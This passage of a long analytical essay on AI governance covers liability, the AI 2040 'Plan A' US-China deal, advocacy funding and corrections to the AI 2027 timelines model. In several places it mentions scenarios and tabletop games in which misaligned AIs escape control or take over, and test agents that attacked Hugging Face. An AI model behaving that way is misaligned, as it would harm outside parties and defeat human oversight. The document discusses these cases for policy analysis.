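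Liability works through a chain of events that takes time. The comparison below pairs AI 2027 with an imagined fifteen-year rollout.

| Step | In AI 2027 | In a slow rollout |
|---|---|---|
| An AI harms someone outside the company | Agent-4 works inside OpenBrain, so there may be no outside victim until it is too late | Customers use each new system, and some of them suffer losses |
| The victim sues | About a month passes between Agent-4's arrival and the committee's vote | Courts decide early cases while later systems are still in development |
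| The company pays | Damages look small beside the prize of superintelligence | Insurers charge careless companies more |
| The company takes more care | The decisive choice is already in the past | The next system is safer |

The same law fails in one scenario and may succeed in the other, so whoever chooses the scenario strongly influences how the law is judged. This is also true of the policies the group favours. A treaty against automated AI research looks essential if such research would produce superintelligence within a year. If the same progress would take thirty years, the treaty could delay useful technology for little benefit, and might collapse long before the danger arrived.

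The group concedes much of this. It accepts that someone who mainly fears criminals with AI can reasonably expect the courts to survive long enough to make a company pay. It criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still propose liability. It also accepts that a law can be a useful part of a larger package. For such partial measures, it suggests finding a scenario in which the measure matters, then asking how far that scenario departs from the most likely future. Kokotajlo's reported view that liability is necessary but not sufficient fits this approach.

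Events may not fit neatly into either column. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test, as Agent-4 is in the story, but they harmed an outside company that could sue. A scenario writer who assumed that dangerous systems do no visible damage until they take over would have missed the case where liability would help most.

The AI Futures Project calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of its method, because even a best guess may be unlikely. This risk applies to writers as much as to readers. The project recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible scenarios.

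### From prediction to recommendation

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 and described it as what should happen, not what will. But the AI Futures Project says that only the governments' adoption of the plan is a recommendation, and that the effects that follow are predictions.

In the story, Congress passes only a minor transparency law in 2027, and by 2028 AI is the main subject of the presidential election. The candidates argue over five plans.

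| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as it can |
| C | Slows by a few months at most, so as to stay ahead of China |
| B | Slows a little and also holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slow, public and verified path to superintelligence |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

The winner chooses Plan A, and the two countries reach a deal in 2029. Because of the deal, companies build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030.

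Because neither government trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. In the plan Astral Codex Ten describes, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy power use of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites where each side's auditors can monitor the other.

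Each site is either a data centre that serves customers or a research centre. The data centres keep customers' conversations private, but limits on the connections between chips make them very inefficient for training new models. The research centres publish their work, including how companies train each model. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". Outside scientists could then check the safety work, and governments could see who was breaking the rules. Publication would also let dozens of companies in several countries catch up, so no single company or president would control the only advanced AI.

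This arrangement creates a new danger, which Tom Davidson of Forethought has called "dry tinder". The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, a new race would go much faster than the one the deal had prevented. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times the computing power would make research about three times as fast, and a hundred times would make it ten times as fast.

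The proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would hold switches that could destroy the other's new data centres. If nobody trusted the switches, America could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The owners would then presumably destroy their own machines before the rival could take them, leaving both countries with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

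Alexander gives several reasons for a delay of about a decade rather than fifty years. Treaties tend not to last. The last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia expired in 2026, and the Iran deal barely lasted two years. Inspectors would also miss some chips. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms would make secret projects easier. A plan for a longer pause would have to solve all of these problems.

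In the slowdown scenario, life still changes very fast. By the mid-2030s, AI matches top human experts in nearly every field, and the deal holds it near that level for several years. According to 80,000 Hours, countries cap economic growth at one doubling a year, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest.

### Why publish a plan that will probably fail?

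The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. When 80,000 Hours asked which part was least likely, he listed a major deal with China, any serious slowdown of the companies, and total research transparency, then chose transparency.

He has said that he would recommend a good policy even to an audience that probably won't listen, but he also has in mind a moment when it might. According to tportal, a Croatian news site reporting on his interview with the *Washington Post*, he expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be familiar in public debate by then. Replying to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog, he had earlier said that the group's first priority was to get the ideas right, followed by explaining them to a wide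 audience and only then, perhaps, reaching powerful people. That order makes sense for a document meant to wait for a crisis, but less so if the crisis is only a year or two away, as he thinks likely.

Alexander recalls Kokotajlo arguing, more modestly, that Plan A should serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme, voters can ask where it would lead and whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A.

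Kokotajlo and his co-authors also think the milder options are too weak. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, about 40% of whom worked for leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop AI more safely. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which leaves one month for safety. A show of hands in one room is weak evidence of what companies would do, but many of those present would know their employers well.

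### The assumption of good American choices

The scenario's premise, in Alexander's words, is that America "makes only good choices", while every other country follows its own interests and obstructs America when doing so benefits it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that this was so far-fetched that smaller problems no longer mattered. The reader added that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asked which president could make this deal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo titled his critique *Selective optimism*.

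Studies of what a policy would do normally assume that a government adopts it. An economist studying a carbon tax, for example, starts with the tax in force. But Plan A needs much more than adoption, because American governments have to carry it out well from 2029 to 2040, through at least two more presidential elections, while AI replaces most of the workforce.

The group's own tabletop exercises show how that could go wrong. About ten of roughly 100 games began with the assumption that America and China had agreed in principle on something like Plan A, though the players still had to work out the terms and decide whether to go through with the deal. On average these games ended much better than the others. But in about two of them, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, the players limited computing power without making research public and learned little about alignment. A new administration then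 lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

Scenario scrutiny itself provides a standard for judging the premise. When a reader objected that Donald Trump often ignores his country's incentives, the reply on the AI Futures Project's blog was that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves against its interests. The plan's supporters then need to argue that the actor will do so. The carefully developed argument about China is that it shares some of America's fears and would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. For America, the story relies on a series of frightening incidents and an election dominated by AI.

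The five plans leave out a lot of politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues see AI and China as a single problem, but a commenter on their launch post doubted that politicians would do so by 2028. The same commenter pointed out that the plans omit a government takeover of the AI companies, which is a simple and potentially popular option.

Kokotajlo has accepted part of the criticism. In the published story, almost nothing important happens in the US before the deal with China. He now wishes the story had America regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He told 80,000 Hours that this would be both more plausible and a better strategy, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already made some sacrifices. Regulation would also start sooner, which matters because he thinks companies may well have automated AI research before the story's date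 for the deal.

He changed his mind mainly because of feedback from other people. Like the missing work on verification, the mistake was about the order of events, but a year of scenario writing did not correct it. The premise may be the reason, since writers who can declare that the president is wise don't have to work out which earlier laws would make a treaty possible. Still, the story was specific enough for readers to see what was missing, which is the main benefit the group claims for publishing it.

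Ngo argued that Kokotajlo and his co-authors reinforce a harmful belief in a race with China, a similar criticism to the one SE Gyges had made of AI 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that they used the idea of a race because policy-makers in Washington already think that way and they wanted to offer them a way out. He added that "maybe he's right" about Ngo's criticism.

### Early uptake

Some of the plan's proposals have already appeared separately from the grand deal. In July Kokotajlo recommended, as an early step, that companies use no more than about 20% of their computing power for research. He made a similar request in his Senate testimony in September, along with the call for transparency. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations developing verification technology, so the step the writers added to their draft now has at least one advocate among funders. Kevin Frazier, who runs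 a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said he would assign *AI 2040* to his students and have them test their own proposals in the same way.

Semafor reported that the plan also drew criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

Kokotajlo was most encouraged by a petition that about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed after the plan came out. It called for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate the slowdown internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. Kokotajlo took the petition as a rejection of Plan D but did not claim credit for it. By August he had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut the one for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Lawfare identified the attack on Hugging Face as what had changed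 in the meantime.

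## How advocates divide money, staff and public messages

Someone has to take a plan such as Plan A to legislators, and few people in AI safety do that for a living. Jason Green-Lowe was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety laws. In the spring of 2025 he began a series of seven essays, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*, arguing that the field had its priorities backward. In the first, he appealed for donations because the Center would have to close unless it raised money within 30 days.

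### Three researchers for every advocate

The third essay estimates that the field has at least three governance researchers for every advocate. Its author used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He sorted people mostly by job title and left out his own staff of ten, who would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to 1 if counted as advocates. He shares the list of names only case by case, because some groups prefer not to be known for this work, so outsiders can't easily check his sorting.

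He thinks the ratio is backwards because research on AI policy mostly does good by making advocates more effective. A surveyor is worth hiring for a crew of a thousand builders but not for a crew of two. He also ranks work by how many steps it is from the decision that matters, a government changing the incentives of AI companies. Advocates are one step away, people who draft bills are two, people who comment on others' proposals are three, and general theories and predictions about AI are at least four.

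The best ratio of researchers to advocates depends on how much research helps each advocate. Suppose influence equals A × R^b, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and b measures that effect. If the total number of people is fixed, influence is greatest when R/A = b. A ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate would therefore be best only if doubling the number of researchers made each advocate about twelve times as effective, which is hard to believe.

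But the formula assumes that researchers who switch to advocacy become as good at it as existing advocates. If they were on average only a tenth as good, the present ratio would be right as long as doubling the research made each advocate a little under 30% more effective. According to the essay, good advocates tend to be extroverts who read strangers quickly, and few researchers have these traits. So the argument is stronger for spending new money on experienced lobbyists than for retraining people already in the field.

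The formula also omits research that reaches officials without an advocate's help, and research that keeps advocates from asking for the wrong law. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how best to respond to AI, or even on whether to hasten its development. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth essay in the series, replies that "the correct level of regulation today is not zero", and that people can see this without knowing whether superintelligence will come in 2027, 2037 or 2047.

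The essay estimates that the Center's proposals would cost about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. It compares this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is valued at $1 million. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the calculation omits the chance that a badly designed law would make a catastrophe more likely, which was a large part of the foundation's concern.

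### Is there time to pass a law?

*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* also estimates how long a law would take. Even with strong support from both parties, Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass a bill introduced in May 2025. An agency would then need to hire staff, write the rules and give companies time to comply, so the rules would be working by about October 2027. But that support didn't exist, and building a mass movement might take three years, so the rules would begin to affect companies sometime in 2030.

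Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. According to the essay, readers who expect more time should still hurry, because governments need to regulate AI companies while the companies are still weak enough to control. A company whose software helps run the armed forces may already be too powerful.

These dates are also a reason to doubt the kind of campaign the essay recommends. In AI 2027, the committee decides in October 2027 whether to keep using Agent-4. If events followed that story, even a popular bill introduced in May 2025 would have produced rules only just in time for the vote, and a mass movement would have arrived about three years too late. Someone who believes the story has reason to move money out of abstract research, but also to prefer methods faster than ordinary legislation, such as an executive order or pressure on a few companies.

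Faster methods also have drawbacks. One reader commented that advocates had taken their proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and that this created lasting Republican opposition to a cause that had been fairly neutral. Another doubted that the opposition would last. Green-Lowe thought that the advocates should have found sponsors in both parties first, and that Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump repealed after taking office, would have reduced the danger only slightly.

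The Center chose to have a bill ready for a crisis. Warnings from prominent figures in AI alarmed Congress in the spring of 2023, but Green-Lowe thinks campaigners wasted the chance because the safety movement had neither a definite policy nor a network to promote one. The Center's strategy depends less on timing, because a drafted bill and friendly congressional aides are useful whenever a crisis comes, though advocates need funding to maintain the bill and those relationships until then.

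### Did AI 2027 need lobbyists?

AI 2027 is a possible counterexample to the claim that research needs advocates to reach anyone. In one discussion, a commenter pointed out that the vice-president had read the scenario and that most of the work behind it was research, which the commenter considered essential to its success. Good research also wins over experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who may do more for the cause than a large number of full-time campaigners.

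A defender of the advocacy argument replied that the main text of AI 2027 was itself an advocacy document. On this view, it tells a compelling story, lets readers choose between a good ending and a bad one with coloured buttons, and is specific enough for a White House official to imagine taking control of computing power and bringing in outside overseers. The research is on separate pages for readers who want more. This describes the website fairly, even though its writers said they weren't recommending the happier ending. AI 2027 also shows the limits of ranking work by its distance from a decision, since a prediction about AI belongs in the most distant group, but this one reached a vice-president.

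Another participant thought both sides risked overrating the scenario's success. Vance's interest was impressive, but it fell far short of officials changing their priorities. This participant wanted Kokotajlo to do less research and spend more time with the 100 to 1,000 most important people, learning each person's beliefs and political constraints. The group could also draft bills and executive orders, and write short memos on objections raised in meetings. It would still need its expertise, because an ordinary lobbyist has no good answer when an aide asks why companies can't simply program in the right goals.

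The AI Futures Project took meetings and ran tabletop exercises, but it spent much of the following year on another long document, *AI 2040*. The White House's decision in the summer of 2025 to speed up AI development is consistent with the warning that being read isn't enough to change policy. It is unclear whether a lobbying campaign would have changed that decision, since the administration had strong reasons of its own and technology companies had far more lobbyists.

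### The Center for AI Policy and the scenario

The Center for AI Policy used AI 2027 in its advocacy on the day the scenario came out. Its *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) retells the scenario, urges policy-makers and the public to absorb it, and calls it "a timeline we need to take seriously". It then asks for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems, which the Center had already recommended to the Trump administration, and says that the United States must act whether superintelligence comes in one year or ten.

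AI 2027's influence on the Center's message is documented, but there is no sign that it changed the Center's policy. The Center had published the first version of its model bill in April 2024, a year before the scenario came out. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had also founded the Center, so it was not an outside group taking up the story.

The bill doesn't address the danger in AI 2027 especially well. It would require private audits of the most advanced models and let a new government office block the release of a model whose audit was inadequate, but in the story Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside the company, before any release. The bill's emergency powers are more relevant, since they would let the government step in while an AI was escaping human control. Green-Lowe expected these powers to help if a takeover needed days or weeks, but thought some intelligence explosions would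 be too fast for any realistic response.

The Center for AI Policy's appeal for money failed, and the group wound down. *AI Policy Weekly #77* lists the projects the staff completed in their last normal week. Over two years, they had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

In the later essays of *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe blames funders for hiring mainly academic researchers and for judging grants too informally. A former member of his staff gave a more mixed account, and wrote that the Center had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise, and that two founding members had left early over disagreements about direction. The former staff member had first assumed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but after talking to people who knew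 them, concluded that most would pay for it but set a very high standard, because a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan or help to pass a bad law.

The Center closed in 2025 despite belief in short timelines, which suggests that such belief does not automatically move money into lobbying. But one closure is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because a badly organised group could fail at any time.

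### How much money goes to advocacy?

The same former staff member roughly estimated total spending on direct advocacy, meaning work such as lobbying for particular laws. Publicly listed grants suggested that less than 2% of AI safety spending went to it. Someone familiar with the funding thought the true share was between 1% and 10%, most likely 2.5%. The former staff member applied this to a guess of $800 million a year for all AI safety spending, and 2.5% of that is $20 million.

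| Figure | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About $20 million a year | Direct advocacy on AI safety, 2025 estimate | The ranges given allow anything from $4 million to $200 million |
| 56 people | Full-time equivalent advocates on American AI governance, 2025 | One person sorted them, mostly by job title |
| $24 million | Meta's spending on lobbying in 2024 | It covers every subject, not only AI |
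| 299 people | Federal lobbyists for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024 | It also covers every subject, and leaves out support staff |

Meta alone probably spent more on lobbying than the entire AI safety field, but much of that money went to issues such as privacy and copyright. The figures for companies are more reliable than the estimates for advocates. Neither set covers 2026, when politicians gave AI much more attention, so current spending may be very different.

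Tax law explains part of the gap. American groups that lobby freely are usually 501(c)(4) organizations, and donors can't deduct gifts to them from taxable income. Many foundations and employers' matching schemes can't give to these groups at all. A foundation that expects AGI in 2028 and wants a law passed by then could therefore be unable to fund the groups lobbying for it.

### 80,000 Hours changes its strategy

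Belief in short timelines also affects how long an organisation will wait for results. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good through their careers, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered subjects such as global health and factory farming. Niel Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the organisation would now put its effort into AGI.

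The main reason was that 80,000 Hours had come to see AGI by 2030 as plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It based this view on combined forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of the limits to building larger systems, the views of people at leading AI companies, and a review of the arguments by the research group Convergence Analysis. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled.

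AI 2027 appeared two weeks after this announcement, so its publication can't have caused the change. Drafts had circulated since the previous December, and someone at 80,000 Hours may have seen one, but the organisation didn't list the scenario among its reasons. Anyone who credits AI 2027 with the field's turn towards short timelines has to allow for decisions like this one, which were made before it was published and for other stated reasons.

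80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that the organisation would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and less to build the wider effective altruism community. Existing articles would stay online, but readers shouldn't expect new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. The job board would still list jobs outside AI, but with a higher bar for including them. The podcast, which had covered many subjects, had to change more than the advising team, which already gave priority to people interested in AI.

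The announcement also suggested that other organisations consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", the time between doing work and seeing its benefit. One reader was disappointed by the announcement despite working on AI full-time, and pointed out that about 30% of effective altruists in a survey said they wouldn't have joined the movement if it hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most, which for many isn't AI. An organisation that used to attract people with a general wish to do good may therefore find fewer recruits for AI work too.

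A staff member replied that the decision could prove a mistake for this reason, because AI risk was smaller than the organisation thought, or because it was "eating the seed corn" of the wider community. She still preferred an organisation that acted on its beliefs. Another commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to restoring its broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level. The organisation had already promised to look for signs that the strategy was failing, but gave no thresholds.

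### What takes years to build

A campaign can't quickly buy everything it needs. Green-Lowe writes that new volunteers in a grassroots movement spend several months learning about the issue before they can persuade anyone else to join, and that a national movement needs many thousands of volunteers. The Center took from June 2023 to January 2025 to assemble a staff of ten. It met with most of the congressional aides responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter, so an aide might need a year or more to learn whether to trust it.

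Training skilled advocates also takes a long time. Most of those working in AI safety have at least ten years' experience, and the former staff member found more than ten fellowships for researchers but none that prepared people directly for advocacy. Experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages hesitate to join a group that has only a year's funding. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* recommends multi-year grants for this reason, even though it argues that superintelligence may be only a few years away.

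A funder who expects AGI soon may see little point in such grants. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, thinks this is often a mistake. She has seen people drop projects that might do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which turn out worse. They treat the median forecast date for AGI as a deadline, forgetting what a project achieves before then and the chance that AGI will come later.

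An invented example shows the size of the error. A quick campaign produces 10 units of benefit every year from 2026, while a training programme produces nothing for three years and then 30 units a year. The probabilities for AGI's arrival are those of the invented forecaster introduced earlier, who considers 2027 the most likely year. Benefits count only in years that begin before AGI arrives.

| Year | Chance AGI has not arrived by 1 January | Quick campaign | Training programme |
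|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 2027 | 94% | 10 | 0 |
| 2028 | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 2029 | 69% | 10 | 30 |
| 2030 | 61% | 10 | 30 |
| 2031 | 55% | 10 | 30 |
| Expected total | | 45.9 | 55.5 |

The training is worth more over the whole distribution, although a planner who treated 2027 as the deadline would count 20 units for the campaign and none for the training. If the chance of reaching 2029 without AGI were 40% instead of 69%, and the chances for 2030 and 2031 fell in proportion, the quick campaign would be worth more. Funders with very short timelines can therefore be right to neglect training, but they need to base that decision on this calculation, not just on the year in a scenario's title.

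### Should a public warning include a date?

The PauseAI leader also wants campaigners to talk less about timelines. In her view, people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, which is enough to justify a pause, and a good intervention shouldn't need revising whenever a new model changes someone's forecast. She believes that dates frighten newcomers without telling them what to do, and can lead audiences to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the evidence. She makes an exception for careful estimates such as AI 2027, which she thinks can be useful for outreach.

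Her critic in the discussion agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought she was judging by people who had followed AI for years. Most people who make important decisions don't expect very powerful AI within the decade and have many other problems. Data-based forecasts had already persuaded some of them, including people in governments, to pay attention. A specific forecast can also help someone who vaguely feels that disaster is inevitable, and timeline models sometimes give later dates than those discussed at AI companies.

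She replied that she and her critic mainly disagreed about whom to convince. She wanted to teach the public first because she expected officials to become more receptive once concern about AI was popular. Her critic put more weight on convincing decision-makers with a detailed case.

Reports from Congress only partly support the critic. According to the Center's staff, at least five offices were surprised in December 2024 to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover employees of AI companies, and one member of Congress didn't know that language models are hard to interpret. Green-Lowe estimated that an average aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An aide with so little time won't read AI 2027 and its research supplements, and may get more from a plain explanation over coffee. Green-Lowe also found that proposals to ban or pause superintelligence research drew blank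 stares and quickly ended the meeting, while proposals for mandatory audits led to further invitations. These are one lobbyist's impressions, from before the events of 2026 made officials more willing to discuss a slowdown.

Surveys of the public don't settle the argument either. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts of earlier job losses did not generally make people more worried, which counts against using a near date to win over voters. But the experiment compared different dates, and people may respond differently to forecasts of extinction than to forecasts of job losses. No published test seems to have compared the same warning about superintelligence with and without a date.

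*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues, much as Green-Lowe did, that AI safety has plenty of ideas but puts too little pressure on governments and companies to apply them. A professional advocate who commented on it agreed, but said that the shift towards advocacy should include research on audiences and messages.

The Center for AI Policy's article on AI 2027 is a compromise between the two approaches. It uses a dated story to catch attention but makes a demand that doesn't depend on the date. Readers may still remember the year better than the qualification. Another participant in the debate over political will worried that a campaign that presents AI 2027 as its picture of the danger will lose credibility if the story doesn't come true.

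## What happens when a forecast is corrected or its date moves

Eleven weeks after AI 2027 came out, the blogger titotal (2025), a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, an audit of the model behind the scenario's date. He had been content to wait for the predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading and he saw people basing life decisions on it, so he worked through the model's code, about 300 lines, and the accompanying explanation.

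The model estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding job as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The model set this horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who developed the model together, each chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

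### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gave a 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. All of them together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first interval. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction a less than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after T / a months.

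| Doublings | Time horizon, in human working time | Months from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29.3 |
| 20 | About 130 years | 39.5 |
| 30 | About 134,000 years | 43.1 |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 |

The expression T / a includes neither the starting horizon nor the horizon a superhuman coder needs. As titotal points out, even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the superhuman coder would still arrive before the end of 2029.

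The curve also hides disagreement. Lifland's requirement was about 80 times Jurkovic's. If every doubling took 4.5 months, AI would meet Jurkovic's requirement after about 45 months and Lifland's after about 73, more than two years later. With shrinking intervals, the figures are about 29 and 37 months. Two people with very different ideas of what the AI must be able to do therefore end up with dates less than eight months apart. (These figures leave out the model's other adjustments.)

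The date depends instead on T, the first doubling time, and a, the reduction with each doubling. The first doubling time varied between runs, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite point 25 to 90 months away. But the reduction was 10% in every run. A reduction of 5% would have doubled the wait from 45 months to 90, and titotal found no explanation for the forecasters' choice of 10%.

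A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting point of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The starting point affected the forecast as a whole because the simulation also included slower curves.

titotal accepted that a formula can be useful for a few years even if it later breaks down. He objected that nothing in the data favoured this one. METR had only 11 data points, and he fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a few months.

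### What else was wrong, and what the authors conceded

The authors preferred the second version of the model, which begins with RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. They described fitting a curve to AI systems' scores on it, but the simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster chose by judgement. titotal first called the description a falsehood, then apologised for the word when he found the ranges in a table, though he still thought the text gave the wrong impression.

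Titotal found that even the "exponential" curve accelerated, because the model included a speedup of AI research by AI whichever curve it used. Applied to earlier years, the formula for this speedup implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI had sped up researchers' work by 3–30%. Alexander had presented a graph as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had used it to show that a new AI system was consistent with that prediction, but the graph hadn't come from the model. Lifland told titotal that the graph was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

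The AI Futures Project thanked titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and paid each of them $500. According to its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version with Lifland's settings. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug that titotal had found accounted for nine months of the delay.

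A 30% chance of such an event within three years is still a good reason for a government to prepare. But in May 2025, a month before the audit, Vance said he had read AI 2027. At that time, this version of the model still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 50%. There is no sign that anyone told the officials who had read the story that the forecast had been corrected.

The error affected Lifland's own forecast less, because he hadn't fully trusted the model. His personal median for a superhuman coder was already 2030. One commenter on the audit concluded that the authors had adjusted the technical details to support their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent. He said he might now add a prominent warning that the forecast relied on judgement, but he was hesitant because readers outside his circle might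 then dismiss it as useless, though he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. Those readers included officials, who were least able to find out for themselves which numbers came from data.

The authors still defend the disputed curve and now think they should have given superexponential growth more weight. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, so an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so they argue that growth must at some stage be faster than exponential if AI is to reach that point. They add that very long projects have many skills in common, so an AI that can finish a 1,000-year project has little left to learn before it can finish a 2,000-year one.

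titotal replied that on their curve the horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff would barely change in that time, and the model counts AI's own help with research separately, so he asked what would cause the jump. The argument from infinity has a further gap. It shows that growth must accelerate before AI surpasses humans at everything, but not that the acceleration has begun, or that it is 10% per doubling, and the forecast date depends on both.

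Outsiders mostly welcomed the exchange. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi praised titotal for sharing his code and letting the AI 2027 authors check his work first. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the faults but argues that such models are still useful. Its author had looked through the code earlier and set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero because it looked suspicious, but had missed most of the other problems.

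### The dates since April 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland have each given many dates for several milestones. The medians below are for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians up to January 2026. The last row subtracts the "about 1.5 years" by which both men moved their medians in April.

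| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland brought his date seven years closer between January 2024 and the scenario's publication, then pushed it back four years by November 2025. He attributed the July 2025 change partly to the corrections to the model and partly to "downlift", a METR study's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers.

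In April 2026 both forecasters reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly covers the "Automated Coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI systems had kept up METR's faster recent trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

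The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came in August and reported slightly earlier dates. It also reported a new favourite method, which uses the speedup programmers get from AI instead of the time horizon. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers already worked at twice their normal speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a company would have an Automated Coder at 20 times normal speed. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

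The weak part of the forecast is its estimate of the present speedup. A METR study suggested a figure as low as 1.04, though METR believed this was too low. Staff at Anthropic put their own speedup at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the lower figure gives a date of spring 2030 and the higher one autumn 2027. Kokotajlo was struck that the new method, the old one and a third based on AI companies' revenue gave him nearly the same answer. However, he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

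The forecasters also changed what their dates mean. Previously, some of them had assumed that nothing would slow AI development, although the documentation implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. All the forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. An official who is considering a slowdown needs to know that the forecasts assume it won't happen.

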